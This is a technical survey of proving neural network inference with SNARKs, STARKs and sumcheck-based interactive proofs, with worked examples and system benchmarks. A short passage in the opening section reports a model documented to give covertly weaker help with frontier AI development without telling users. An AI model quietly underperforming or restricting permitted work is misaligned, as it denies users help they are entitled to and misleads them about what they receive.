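# Proving neural network inference with SNARKs, STARKs and interactive proofs

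## What is proved, and the proof systems it starts from

A client who sends a prompt to a language model on somebody else's computers cannot tell from the returned text which model wrote it. A cryptographic proof of inference is one way to address this problem. The party that ran the neural network attaches evidence that this network, on this input, gives this output. The client checks the evidence without rerunning the network and, in some systems, without seeing its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the network behaves. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field from June 2017. Early systems handled small networks. By November 2026, the system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) could use a single graphics processor to prove the replies of a language model with 32 billion weights.

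Providers have a reason to swap models, since a smaller one costs less to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model of the same family, the right model with its weights rounded to fewer bits, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned variant. Substitution seems common among unofficial resellers of well-known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints at three such resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. The test is probabilistic, so a failure suggests substitution but doesn't prove it. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Official channels have had a milder version of the problem. In June 2026 users objected to a line in the documentation of Anthropic's Claude Fable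 5, under which the model would give less effective help with frontier AI development without telling them. According to Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic then changed this, and flagged requests now visibly fall back to another model.

Auditors can use statistical tests to look for model substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how improbable each reply is under the claimed model and counts the outliers. When an endpoint swapped one reply in ten, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the swap, even with 400 requests. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out closed models. The result applies to the endpoint as a whole, and no such test can settle whether a particular reply is genuine. Trusted hardware and re-execution by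 other parties can, but the first requires trusting the chip maker and the second requires an honest party who holds the weights. As Solberg argues, only a cryptographic proof relies on cryptographic assumptions alone and lets anyone check the reply later without the weights.

### The claim

The claim to prove has the form

y = F(W, x, r).

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, and r is the random seed used to draw each token (a word or piece of a word) from the probabilities the model produces. F is everything about the computation except the weights: the architecture, the arithmetic and the rule for drawing tokens. All of these are public. The weights W may be secret, but the provider publishes a commitment to them, C_W, ahead of time. A commitment is a short value computed from the data, and it binds the provider because nobody can feasibly find a second set of weights that fits the same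 C_W. Without C_W, the claim would be almost meaningless, since a large network very likely has some setting of its weights that yields whatever reply the provider wants.

A server that picked the seed r itself could keep redrawing it until it got a favorable reply, and every redraw would be a correct sample. In *Sable* the client therefore sends a random number, and r is a hash of that number together with C_W, the prompt and the decoding settings. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value that nobody knows how to control. Solberg also includes the stopping rule in the statement. Otherwise the beginning of any valid reply would also pass as valid, and a server could save money by cutting replies short. F must also give exactly one output for each input. Ordinary floating-point inference does not, because its results change with the order of the additions, so *Sable* uses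 an integer version of the network.

The prover runs the network and produces the proof. The verifier checks the proof with far less work than running the network would take. The witness is the set of values the prover uses to satisfy the relation being checked, here the weights and the intermediate results between layers. Peng and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the prompt and the output are public and the weights are part of the witness, which the verifier never needs.

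### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A proof system must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a prover with a false claim almost always fails, whatever it does. The soundness error is the largest probability with which such a prover can succeed. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022), the standard textbook, sets the limit for this error at 1/3 by convention. If an honest prover never fails, the verifier can run the protocol 81 times in sequence and accept only if every run succeeds, which brings the error below 2⁻¹²⁸. Practical systems reach this level with less computation by working with larger numbers.

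An interactive proof is sound against any cheating prover, even one with unlimited computing power. In an argument, convincing proofs of false claims may exist, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation. Nearly every system for neural networks is an argument, and this weaker guarantee allows short proofs and secrecy.

Many arguments also establish knowledge, meaning that the prover holds a valid witness. Inference needs this property because C_W is a few hundred bits long and the weights run to gigabytes, so a vast number of weight sets share any given C_W, although nobody can find two of them. At least one of these sets probably produces the false reply. The statement that suitable weights exist would then be true even though the reply is false, so the client needs to know that the server has them.

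Zero knowledge is a third, optional property. The glossary *Zero-Knowledge (ZK)* defines it formally using a simulator, a program that is given only the public statement but produces messages that the verifier cannot distinguish from a real exchange. If such a program exists, the verifier learns nothing about the witness from the real exchange. The property covers only the proof, so a client can still infer whatever the replies themselves reveal about the weights. *Sable* is sound but not zero-knowledge, so Solberg offers it for models whose weights are already public.

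### Finite fields and multilinear extensions

The proof systems below do their arithmetic in a finite field, usually the integers modulo a prime p. With p = 97, for instance, 138 becomes 138 − 97 = 41. Addition, subtraction and multiplication work as usual, and division by anything except zero works too. *Sable* uses p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, which fits into a 32-bit machine word.

Fields are useful here because a non-zero polynomial of degree d in one variable over a field has at most d roots. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma extends this to many variables. If two different polynomials have total degree at most d, they agree at a random point with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. When |F| is much larger than d, one random evaluation will almost surely distinguish them.

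To use this on a neural network, one has to turn tables of numbers into polynomials. Take a table of four values, 0, 1, 2 and 6, at the positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Exactly one polynomial of degree at most one in each variable passes through them:

g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + x₂.

This g is the multilinear extension of the table. It agrees with the table at the 0/1 points and also has values everywhere else, such as g(4, 10) = 8 + 120 + 10 = 138, or 41 modulo 97. In general a table f with 2ⁿ entries has an extension in n variables, and its value at a point r is a weighted sum of the entries,

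f̃(r) = Σₓ eq(r, x) · f(x), with eq(r, x) = Πⱼ (rⱼxⱼ + (1 − rⱼ)(1 − xⱼ)),

where x runs over all 0/1 points. At (4, 10) the four weights are 27, −30, −36 and 40, and 27·0 − 30·1 − 36·2 + 40·6 is 138 again. A weight matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns becomes a polynomial in 20 variables in the same way.

A single wrong table entry changes the extension at most points. Changing the last entry from 6 to 7 adds the term x₁x₂ to g. The old and new polynomials then agree only where x₁ or x₂ is zero, which is at 193 of the 9,409 points modulo 97. Changing one of the table's four entries therefore changes the extension at about 98% of points.

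### Sumcheck

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and sumcheck is a protocol for checking a large sum without adding it up. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised it around 1990. The prover claims a value for the sum of a polynomial over all 0/1 points, and the protocol removes one variable per round until a single evaluation of the polynomial is left to check. For the g above, the sum over the four points is 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9.

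In round one, the prover leaves the first variable as X, sums over the second, and sends the resulting polynomial: g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 2X + (5X + 1) = 7X + 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum: 1 + 8 = 9. The verifier then draws a random field element, say 4, and computes 7·4 + 1 = 29. The prover must now show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 29, which is a claim about two values instead of four.

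In round two the prover sends g(4, Y) = 13Y + 8. The verifier checks that 8 + 21 = 29, draws another random element, say 10, and computes 13·10 + 8 = 138 = 41. The remaining claim is that g(4, 10) = 41. The verifier evaluates g once, finds 41 and accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed 10 instead of 9. The correct polynomial, 7X + 1, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different one, perhaps 8X + 1, which passes because 1 + 9 = 10. But 8X + 1 and 7X + 1 agree only at X = 0. The challenge 4 commits the prover to 33, while the true value is 29, so it must send another false polynomial. It could send 17Y + 8, which passes because 8 + 25 = 33 and agrees with the correct 13Y + 8 only at Y = 0. At the challenge 10, the prover's polynomial gives 178, which is 81 modulo 97, but the verifier computes 41 and rejects the claim. The prover escapes detection only if the challenge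 in one of the two rounds is a point where its false polynomial agrees with the correct one.

For n variables and degree at most d in each, the soundness error is at most nd/|F|. In the example that is 2/97, about 2%. *Sable* draws its sumcheck challenges from an extension field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, so for a sum over 2³⁰ terms with degree 3, the bound is 90/2¹²⁴, below 2⁻¹¹⁷. The verifier checks 30 short rounds instead of doing a billion additions, but the prover still has to work through the whole table.

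The protocol is secure only if the prover doesn't know the challenge when it sends its polynomial. If it had known the challenge would be 4, it could have sent 57 − 7X. The values at 0 and 1 are 57 and 50, which add up to 107 = 10, so the false claim passes. The value at 4 is 57 − 28 = 29, which is correct, so the prover could follow the rest of the protocol honestly.

### Polynomial commitments and the Fiat-Shamir transform

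In the example, the verifier had the formula for g. In a proof of inference, g comes from weights and activations that the verifier doesn't hold, so it can't compute the final evaluation itself. One solution is a polynomial commitment, a short value that binds the prover to a polynomial. The prover sends the commitment before it sees any challenge. When the sumcheck ends at a random point, the prover states the polynomial's value there and proves that the committed polynomial takes that value. Several constructions exist, and they differ considerably in proving time, verification time and proof size.

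The back-and-forth is also inconvenient, because the verifier would have to be online and a third party couldn't check anything afterwards. The Fiat-Shamir transform removes it. Each time the verifier would have drawn a random number, the prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the challenge. The prover can't fit its message to the challenge, because any change to the message changes the challenge. The transform works for sumcheck because the verifier only draws public random numbers and checks equations. The result is a single file that anyone can verify at any time.

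A cheating prover who computes the hashes alone can try repeatedly in private and publish only the attempt that works, whereas in a live exchange it gets one attempt. With the field of 97 elements, about a hundred tries would be enough. Solberg states the general bound that if the interactive protocol has an error of ε in every round, a cheating prover that makes Q hash computations succeeds with probability at most about Qε. For *Sable* ε is 2⁻¹⁰³, so even 2⁶⁰ hash computations give a chance of at most about 2⁻⁴³. The analysis treats the hash function as a truly random function. Cryptographers generally accept this idealisation but cannot prove it for any real hash.

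### Three families of proof systems

Doubly efficient interactive proofs stay closest to plain sumcheck. Interactive proofs date from 1985, but in the early ones even the honest prover needed more than polynomial time. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; first published in 2008) introduced a protocol, now called GKR, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in time nearly linear in the length of the input. GKR treats the computation as a layered circuit and works from the output back to the input. One sumcheck per layer turns a claim about a single point of that layer's extension into a claim about a single point of the layer before it. At the end only the input is left, and the verifier evaluates its extension directly. The prover commits to nothing, and soundness holds even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. The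 circuit should be shallow, because the verifier's work grows with the depth, and regular enough that the verifier can quickly evaluate the wiring predicates, the functions that record which gates feed which. Neural networks suit this well because they are layered and repetitive. But the weights count as input. A verifier that has to read 32 billion of them saves much less work, and it cannot read them at all if they are secret. Interactive proofs alone are unlikely to fix this. Sumcheck alone is neither zero-knowledge nor short relative to the witness, according to a post from the standards initiative ZKProof (2020), and strong evidence suggests that no interactive proof can be short in that sense.

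To use a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) over a constraint system, the designer first writes the whole computation as a list of small equations over the field. In R1CS, the common format, each equation contains at most one product of two unknowns. The unknowns are called the witness, and they include the weights and every intermediate value that appears in an equation. The prover commits to all of them, or to polynomials that encode them, and then proves that every equation holds. The constructions that descend from work by Gennaro, Gentry, Parno and Raykova tend to give proofs of constant length, however large the computation. Soundness holds only against provers with bounded computing power, and it depends on the hardness of specific problems, typically in elliptic-curve groups. Many of these systems also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public keys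 from secret random numbers and then destroys the secrets. Anyone who kept the secrets could forge proofs, so a client who worries about the provider's honesty has good reason to care who ran the setup.

STARKs (scalable transparent arguments of knowledge) need no trusted setup. The prover records the computation in a table called the trace, with one row per step and a fixed set of equations relating neighbouring rows. It treats each column as a polynomial and evaluates it at more points than the column has entries. This is a Reed-Solomon code and, like the multilinear extension, it turns a small change in the data into a change in nearly all the encoded values. The prover commits to the whole trace in this extended form with a tree of hashes, then opens a few random positions. The verifier uses these to check that the columns are at least close to valid encodings and that the equations hold.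 The textbook chapter *Frontiers and Open Problems* names collision-resistant hashing as the only assumption, though the non-interactive version also assumes the idealised hash of Fiat-Shamir. Quantum computers are a smaller threat to hashing than to elliptic curves because the best known quantum attack on hashing gives a quadratic speedup, which longer hashes offset. STARK proofs tend to be much larger than those of SNARKs with a trusted setup.

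The families overlap. A non-interactive STARK is also a SNARK, and Thaler describes building a SNARK by combining an interactive protocol with a polynomial commitment and then applying Fiat-Shamir. *Sable* combines sumcheck and GKR from the first family with Reed-Solomon codes and hash trees from the third. A later survey, *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025), finds that the prover spends most of its work committing to data and proving that the committed data is well-formed, and argues that sumcheck is the way to reduce both. For neural networks, the amount of committed data is very large. When *Sable* proves a single sequence of 16,384 tokens through its 32-billion-weight model, the trace has about 600 billion committed field elements.

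## Compiling a network into a general-purpose circuit

The most direct way to prove an inference is to translate the network into equations that an existing proof system accepts, then run that system unchanged. Cryptographers call the translated computation a circuit or a constraint system. This works for any computation with a fixed number of steps, so neural networks need no new cryptography. The drawback is that the prover must do work for every equation, and a large network needs billions of them.

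### One neuron in three formats

A neuron with two inputs multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU to the sum, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs 5 and 4, weights 3 and −2, and bias 1, the sum is s = 15 − 8 + 1 = 8, and the output y is also 8.

R1CS, short for rank-one constraint system, collects all the values in one vector z, which also contains the constant 1, and expresses the computation as

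(Az) ∘ (Bz) = Cz.

A, B and C are public matrices, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each row is one equation, in which a weighted sum of the values times another weighted sum equals a third. The neuron's sum takes two equations, with m standing for the first product:

w₁ · x₁ = m

w₂ · x₂ = s − m − b.

With numbers filled in, the equations are 3 · 5 = 15 and −2 · 4 = 8 − 15 − 1. The additions need no equations of their own, so a neuron with n inputs takes n equations, one per multiplication.

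ReLU is harder to express because a finite field has no negative numbers. Modulo 97, −3 is the same element as 94, and no short equation distinguishes negative numbers from large ones. If s lies between −16 and 15, the prover can instead supply the five binary digits of s + 16, d₄ to d₀. For each digit, an equation d · (d − 1) = 0 forces it to be 0 or 1, and one more equation forces the digits to represent s + 16. The top digit is 1 exactly when s is not negative, so a last equation, d₄ · s = y, gives the output y. For s = 8 the digits are 11000 and y is 8. For s = −3 they are 01101 and y is 0. A five-bit ReLU takes seven equations, and a b-bit one takes b + 2.

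Plonk-style systems, which take their name from a proof system called Plonk, arrange the values in a grid. The best-known one among neural network compilers is halo2. Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024), in *ZKML*, describe its rules. A custom gate is a polynomial equation that the designer picks and switches on for certain rows. A copy constraint forces two cells to be equal, and a lookup constraint forces a group of cells to appear in a fixed table. The neuron then needs only two rows. The first holds 5, 4, 3, −2, 1 and 8, under the gate

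s − b − x₁w₁ − x₂w₂ = 0.

The second row holds 8 and 8, and a lookup constraint checks that this pair appears in a table of all pairs (s, ReLU(s)). A copy constraint forces the 8 at the end of the first row to equal the 8 at the start of the second. ReLU uses two cells instead of the b + 2 that the binary digits would use, but the table needs at least 2ᵇ rows.

In a STARK, the neuron's execution trace has columns for the input x, the weight w and a running total a:

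| Row | x | w | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The rule linking each row to the next is a_next = a + w · x. Two boundary conditions set the first total to the bias and the last to s, and extra columns can hold the digits for ReLU. A single rule covers a neuron of any length, which suits repetitive computations. However, a rule about neighbouring rows cannot check that the 5 in row 0 is the same 5 that an earlier layer produced thousands of rows before. The designer needs an additional argument for that, whereas R1CS uses the same unknown twice and halo2 has copy constraints.

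### Counting the equations

Even a single large layer produces a very large circuit. Multiplying a 4,096 × 5,120 matrix by a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix takes 4,096 · 5,120 · 5,120 multiplications, or about 1.07 × 10¹¹, while the two inputs and the output together hold only about 6.8 × 10⁷ numbers. In R1CS, each multiplication becomes an equation with its own intermediate value, so the prover handles about 1,600 times as many values as the matrices contain. At 32 bytes each, the usual size in elliptic-curve systems, the intermediate values take up 3.4 terabytes. A halo2 grid with ten columns fits four products and a running total into each row, so it would need 100 times the 2²⁸ rows that the public setup used by ZKML supports.

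Applying a 16-bit ReLU to all 21 million outputs by splitting each into binary digits adds 18 equations per output, about 3.8 × 10⁸ in total. That is only a third of one percent of the number needed for the multiplications. With a more efficient check for matrix products, however, the activation functions can easily require more of the prover's work than the multiplications do.

Each equation also takes a lot of computation to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) attributes this partly to the arithmetic, because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while a field element may have 256 bits and multiplying two of them takes many machine operations. The prover also has to commit to the values. With one hash-based scheme, committing to and proving a single polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients takes 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. The products in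 the example would fill 400 such polynomials, so at that rate one matrix multiplication would take about two days. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead of general-purpose SNARKs at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times ordinary execution. Memory can run out even sooner, and *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason general-purpose systems don't scale to networks with many matrix products.

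Making the weights constants sharply reduces the number of equations. The sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b then contains no product of two unknowns, so R1CS needs no equation for it. Benno and colleagues describe how Bionetta, a system built on the SNARK Groth16, does this. Because the circuit then contains the weights, every new version of the model needs a new circuit and a new trusted setup. Fixing the weights also doesn't help with the attention layers of a language model, which multiply two matrices that both depend on the prompt.

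### What compilers gained

The first improvements came from writing the same computation with fewer equations. *vCNN* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2020) did this for convolutions, the layers of image networks that slide a small grid of weights across a picture. For a grid of l weights and an input of n values, the usual translation needs on the order of l · n multiplications. vCNN uses a representation whose proving work grows with l + n, which made proofs 20 times faster for a small digit classifier and 18,000 times faster for VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million weights. A vCNN proof for VGG-16 would still take 31 hours, according to a later estimate that Chen and colleagues cite in their ZKML comparison. ZEN, a compiler from 2021, also targeted R1CS and packed several low-precision numbers into one field element, so that one equation could replace several. Both systems handled only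 convolutional networks with ReLU, and in practice only small ones.

ZKML added support for other architectures, including language models and Twitter's recommendation model. It translates TensorFlow models into halo2 and offers several ways to build each operation. Which one is fastest to prove depends on the rest of the grid. The number of rows must be a power of two, so one row too many nearly doubles the proving time. Suppose a grid has ten columns and 2²⁰ rows, of which 100 are free, and the network needs one more 16-bit ReLU. A lookup would add three columns of about a million cells each. Splitting the number into binary digits with the existing gates would use 32 of the free rows and leave the grid the same size. If the network needed 2¹⁸ of these ReLUs, the digits would take 2²³ rows, and the lookup would be the better choice.

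ZKML's optimiser simulates the possible layouts and estimates the proving time of each from a few benchmarks of the machine. This took 185 seconds for a distilled GPT-2, a compressed version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, whereas timing every layout with real proofs would have taken an estimated twelve days. The chosen layouts made proving up to 2.3 times faster than a fixed grid of 40 columns did. Having several versions of each operation made a larger difference, as proofs for one recommendation model took about 25 times as long without them. ZKML can also use a random vector to check a matrix product instead of recomputing it in the circuit.

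EZKL also runs on halo2 and takes models in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. It uses lookup tables for functions such as ReLU, but Benno and colleagues note that the tables become too big for wide ranges of values, and that halo2 doesn't exploit the structure of matrix products. *TeleSparse* (2025) keeps halo2 and changes the network, removing weights and rescaling neurons so that their values fit into smaller tables. This reduced the prover's memory by 67% and the proving time by 46%, and lowered accuracy by about 1%.

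Polyhedra Network's *zkPyTorch* uses a different backend, the company's own GKR prover Expander. It converts the network to integers, uses fast Fourier transforms for convolutions and lookup tables for non-linear functions, and spreads the work over processor cores. For language models, it treats the prompt and the finished reply as one long prompt. A single pass then produces the model's prediction at every position, and one proof shows that the predictions match the reply, which avoids a separate proof for each token.

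*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) moved further from the single circuit. Its compiler first simplifies the network. For example, an ONNX file may express the activation function GeLU as eight arithmetic layers, which ZKTorch replaces with one lookup. The compiler then builds each layer from a set of 20 basic blocks, such as addition, table lookup and multiplication by a fixed matrix, which together cover 61 common layer types. Each block has its own small protocol. Thousands of small proofs would take up a lot of space, so the prover merges pairs of them by taking random combinations. It arranges the merges in a tree so that many can run at once, which made proving up to six times faster than merging one after another.

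| System | Network | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | VGG-16 | 32 virtual cores, 256 GB | 637 s |
| ZKML | Distilled GPT-2, 81 million weights | 128 virtual cores, 1 TB | 3,652 s |
| EZKL | nanoGPT, 0.25 million weights | 24 threads | 237 s |
| zkPyTorch | VGG-16 | 1 thread | 6.3 s |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion weights | 1 thread | 150 s per token |
| ZKTorch | GPT-2, as in ZKML | 64 threads, 4 TB | 599 s |
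| ZKTorch | LLaMA-2-7B, one token | 64 threads, 4 TB | 2,646 s |

Only some of these rows are comparable. The ZKTorch team also ran ZKML on its own machine, where the GPT-2 proof took 3,601 seconds, so the sixfold gain is solid. The EZKL time comes from Polyhedra Network, a competitor, and the ZKTorch paper gives 966 seconds for a nanoGPT with a million weights. The zkPyTorch times are harder to judge because the preprint describes no experimental setup, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of published proving times. Polyhedra's product page, also titled *zkPyTorch*, gives about 2.2 seconds for VGG-16 instead of 6.3. The 150 seconds per token may well be an average over a long batch, in which case proving a single token would take longer.

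Checking the proofs can also be slow. ZKTorch's verifier takes 100 seconds for one token of LLaMA-2-7B, far longer than a server takes to run the model on that token. For 3D-UNet, a network for medical scans, proving takes six and a half days and checking takes four hours. Such a proof still lets the provider keep its weights secret, but it doesn't save the client any computing.

Provers built around the structure of a language model are much faster than those that compile the model into a general-purpose circuit. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that *zkGPT* is about 185 times faster than ZKML.

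### Six backends on the same networks

Comparisons between published systems usually mix the effects of the compiler, the network and the machine. In *The Cost of Intelligence*, Cao, Cosby and colleagues at the company Modulus Labs partly avoided this by running the same networks on six proof systems. They released the study in January 2023 and added it to the ePrint archive in May 2026. They measured proving time and memory for multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers, of increasing width and depth. Kudelski Security's *ZKML verifiable machine learning using zero knowledge proof* puts the largest network at 18 million parameters.

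The six systems cover all the formats above. Groth16 and Gemini take R1CS, Halo2 and Plonky2 take Plonk-style grids, and Winterfell takes an execution trace. The sixth, zkCNN, is a GKR prover designed for neural networks. Their bottlenecks differ accordingly. As Xia and colleagues explain, provers that commit with elliptic curves spend their time computing weighted sums of millions of curve points. Plonk-style provers also compute a Fourier transform over a finite field, and hash-based provers spend their time on encoding and hashing. Hardware that speeds up only one of these operations therefore helps some provers a lot and others hardly at all.

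For one small network, the forward pass took 0.008 seconds and a proof with zkCNN's approach took 0.6 seconds. Cao and colleagues call this a blowup on the order of 1,000, but noze points out that the ratio of the two timings is 75. Both numbers are far below the 100,000 or more that Benno and colleagues give for general-purpose SNARKs, although that figure comes from a different workload. Cao and colleagues concluded that production use would need a custom prover.

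### Proving every processor instruction

A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, is even more general. The developer compiles an ordinary inference program for a simple processor, often RISC-V, and the zkVM proves that the processor executed each instruction correctly. The developer doesn't have to write a circuit for the network, and the program may contain branches and loops of any length. ZKML supports neither, so its language models need inputs of a fixed length.

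A zkVM has to prove extra work around every multiplication. To add w · x to a running total, a simple processor loads the weight, loads the input, multiplies and adds, then updates the loop counter and jumps back. Even without the loop instructions, the example layer takes more than 4 × 10¹¹ instructions. For each instruction, the zkVM proves that the processor fetched the right one and used the right registers. For each load, it also proves that the value is the one last written to that address.

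A neural network needs little of this machinery, because the order of its reads and writes is known before it runs. Benno and colleagues used this fact when they adapted Jolt, a zkVM for RISC-V, into Jolt Atlas. They kept its lookup arguments and sumchecks but replaced the processor instructions with ONNX operations on whole tensors (arrays of numbers). This removes the registers and makes checking memory much simpler.

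### What a general backend offers

Model designs change quickly, and a protocol written for one design can become obsolete. With a general backend, a new activation function often requires only a new lookup table. ZKTorch's 61 layer types covered every model in the edge category of MLPerf, an industry benchmark that includes image classifiers, a language model and an image generator. Polyhedra Network later extended zkPyTorch to Google's Gemma 3, as it describes in *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI*.

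Developers can also share tools. According to Inference Labs' *Benchmarks*, EZKL is open source, regularly adds support for new layers, and lets users check proofs on the command line, in a browser-compatible format or in a blockchain contract. *JSTprove* (2025) presents a toolkit that gives machine learning engineers with no training in cryptography a simpler interface to Expander.

Security reviews of the backend also carry over. ZKML inherits halo2's soundness and zero knowledge, and it reuses a public trusted setup with more than 75 participants, which is safe as long as at least one of them destroyed their secret. But an audit of the backend doesn't cover the translation from network to equations. If the compiler left out the equation that forces a digit to be 0 or 1, a dishonest prover could choose values that turn a negative sum into a positive output, and halo2 would correctly prove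 that the remaining equations hold. Chen and colleagues list this as a major concern for every system of this kind, and ZKML has no formal proof that its circuits match the original networks.

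## Checking matrix products and convolutions without redoing them

Checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it, and the fast provers for neural networks rely on this. A general-purpose circuit instead repeats every multiplication in the network.

### Freivalds' check

Rūsiņš Freivalds found the simplest method in the 1970s. To check that AB = C, the verifier picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. The verifier only multiplies matrices by vectors, which takes one multiplication per matrix entry. For the previous section's example layer, that is 6.8 × 10⁷ multiplications, about 1,600 times fewer than computing the product.

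Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with all arithmetic modulo 97. For x = (2, 5), Bx is (40, 54), and both A(Bx) and Cx are (148, 336), or (51, 45) modulo 97. If the prover changes the 50 in C to 51, the second entry of Cx becomes 341, or 50 modulo 97, instead of 45, and the verifier detects the error. The change adds x₂ to that entry, so the verifier misses it only when x₂ = 0, which has probability 1/97 for a random x. In general, over a field F, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/|F|, and the prover does no extra work.

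As in sumcheck, the prover must not know the challenge in advance. If it knew that x would be (2, 5), it could replace the second row of C with (48, 48), because 2·48 + 5·48 is also 336.

Freivalds' check works well for a single product. But in a network, each layer's output feeds the next, so using the check on every layer would require the client to receive every intermediate matrix in full. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) proposed a protocol in which the prover does slightly more computation but the intermediate matrices stay on the server.

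### The product sumcheck

The protocol starts from a claim about one value of C's multilinear extension. Each entry of C is a sum over the inner dimension, the one that A's columns and B's rows share. The same equation holds for the extensions at any row point r and column point c:

C̃(r, c) = Σₖ Ã(r, k) · B̃(k, c),

where k runs over the 0/1 points that label the inner dimension. To see why, note that both sides have degree at most one in each coordinate of r and c, and that they agree whenever r and c are 0/1 points. Only one polynomial fits that description, so the two sides agree everywhere.

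In the example, take the row point 3 and the column point 5. The two rows then get the weights 1 − 3 = −2 and 3, and the two columns get −4 and 5. The claim is

C̃(3, 5) = 8·19 − 10·22 − 12·43 + 15·50 = 166 = 69.

The prover uses the row weights to fold the rows of A into one row, −2·(1, 2) + 3·(3, 4) = (7, 8). It uses the column weights to fold the columns of B into one column, −4·(5, 7) + 5·(6, 8) = (10, 12). The sum over the inner dimension is 7·10 + 8·12 = 166, the expected value.

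A sumcheck now removes the inner dimension. With only two terms in the sum, one round is enough. The folded row of A extends to 7 + X and the folded column of B to 10 + 2X, so the prover sends their product,

(7 + X)(10 + 2X) = 2X² + 24X + 70.

The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total: 70 + 96 = 166. It then draws a random challenge, say 2, where the polynomial equals 126, or 29 modulo 97. The verifier must now check that Ã(3, 2) · B̃(2, 5) = 29. It evaluates both extensions, gets 9 and 14, and accepts because 9 · 14 = 126 ≡ 29 (mod 97).

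Suppose the prover again claims 51 instead of 50. The claim at (3, 5) rises by 15 to 181, which is 84 modulo 97. The honest polynomial no longer passes, since 70 + 96 is 69, not 84. The prover could send 2X² + 39X + 70, which passes because 70 + 111 = 181. But at the challenge 2 this polynomial equals 156, or 59, while 9·14 is 126, or 29, so the verifier rejects.

With the best possible strategy, the prover gets the false claim accepted about 4.1% of the time. As with the earlier table of four values, changing the last entry leaves the extension the same at 193 of the 9,409 pairs of points, and the verifier can't detect the error if it picks one of those. For any other pair, the prover needs a false quadratic, which can agree with the true one at no more than two of the 97 challenges. In the field Thaler used, with p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the same calculation gives a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁹.

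Folding takes one multiplication for each entry of A and B. The sumcheck then works on two vectors that halve in length every round. For the example layer, which needs 13 rounds, this adds about 4.7 × 10⁷ multiplications to the 1.07 × 10¹¹ needed to compute C, an increase of 0.04%. The prover can compute C by any method, such as a fast library on a graphics processor, because the protocol doesn't use the individual products. With GKR on an ordinary multiplication circuit, the prover has to evaluate all of those products and may have to store them.

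Thaler's measurements agree with this count. Multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices took 18.23 seconds with ordinary 64-bit integers and 73.65 seconds in the field. The prover's additional work took 0.13 seconds. The verifier's work took longer, 2.89 seconds, because it read the matrices as a stream and kept only a few numbers in memory.

### Passing claims from layer to layer

In the example, the verifier had B and could compute B̃(2, 5) = 14 itself. If B were the output of an earlier layer, the verifier would accept 14 provisionally and start another sumcheck to test it. As in GKR, each claim is reduced to a claim about the previous layer, until the last one is about the prompt or image, which the client has. If that final claim is true, all the others are almost certainly true. The soundness errors of the layers add up, but each is tiny in a large field.

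The client receives a few dozen field elements per product instead of a whole matrix. Thaler's example is computing the diameter of a graph, the largest number of steps between any two nodes. A server can find it by repeatedly multiplying a matrix that records the graph's edges. For a million nodes, the proof takes kilobytes, while sending just one intermediate matrix would take terabytes.

Two claims about the same matrix can arise when a server squares a matrix, or when a network has residual connections, where a layer's output both enters the next layer and bypasses it. Each claim gives the value of the matrix's extension at one point. GKR merges the two claims into one. The prover sends the extension's values along the line through the two points, as a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks this polynomial against both claims, then picks a random point on the line and continues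 with the single claim about the extension's value there.

The chain can include layers other than matrix products. In *Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing*, Balbás, Fiore and colleagues (2023) prove a general composition theorem, which states that any protocol can serve as a link if it reduces a claim about the output's extension at a random point to a claim of the same form about the input. A designer can therefore develop a protocol for one new layer type and combine it with existing ones. The team used this method to build a proof system for recurrent networks.

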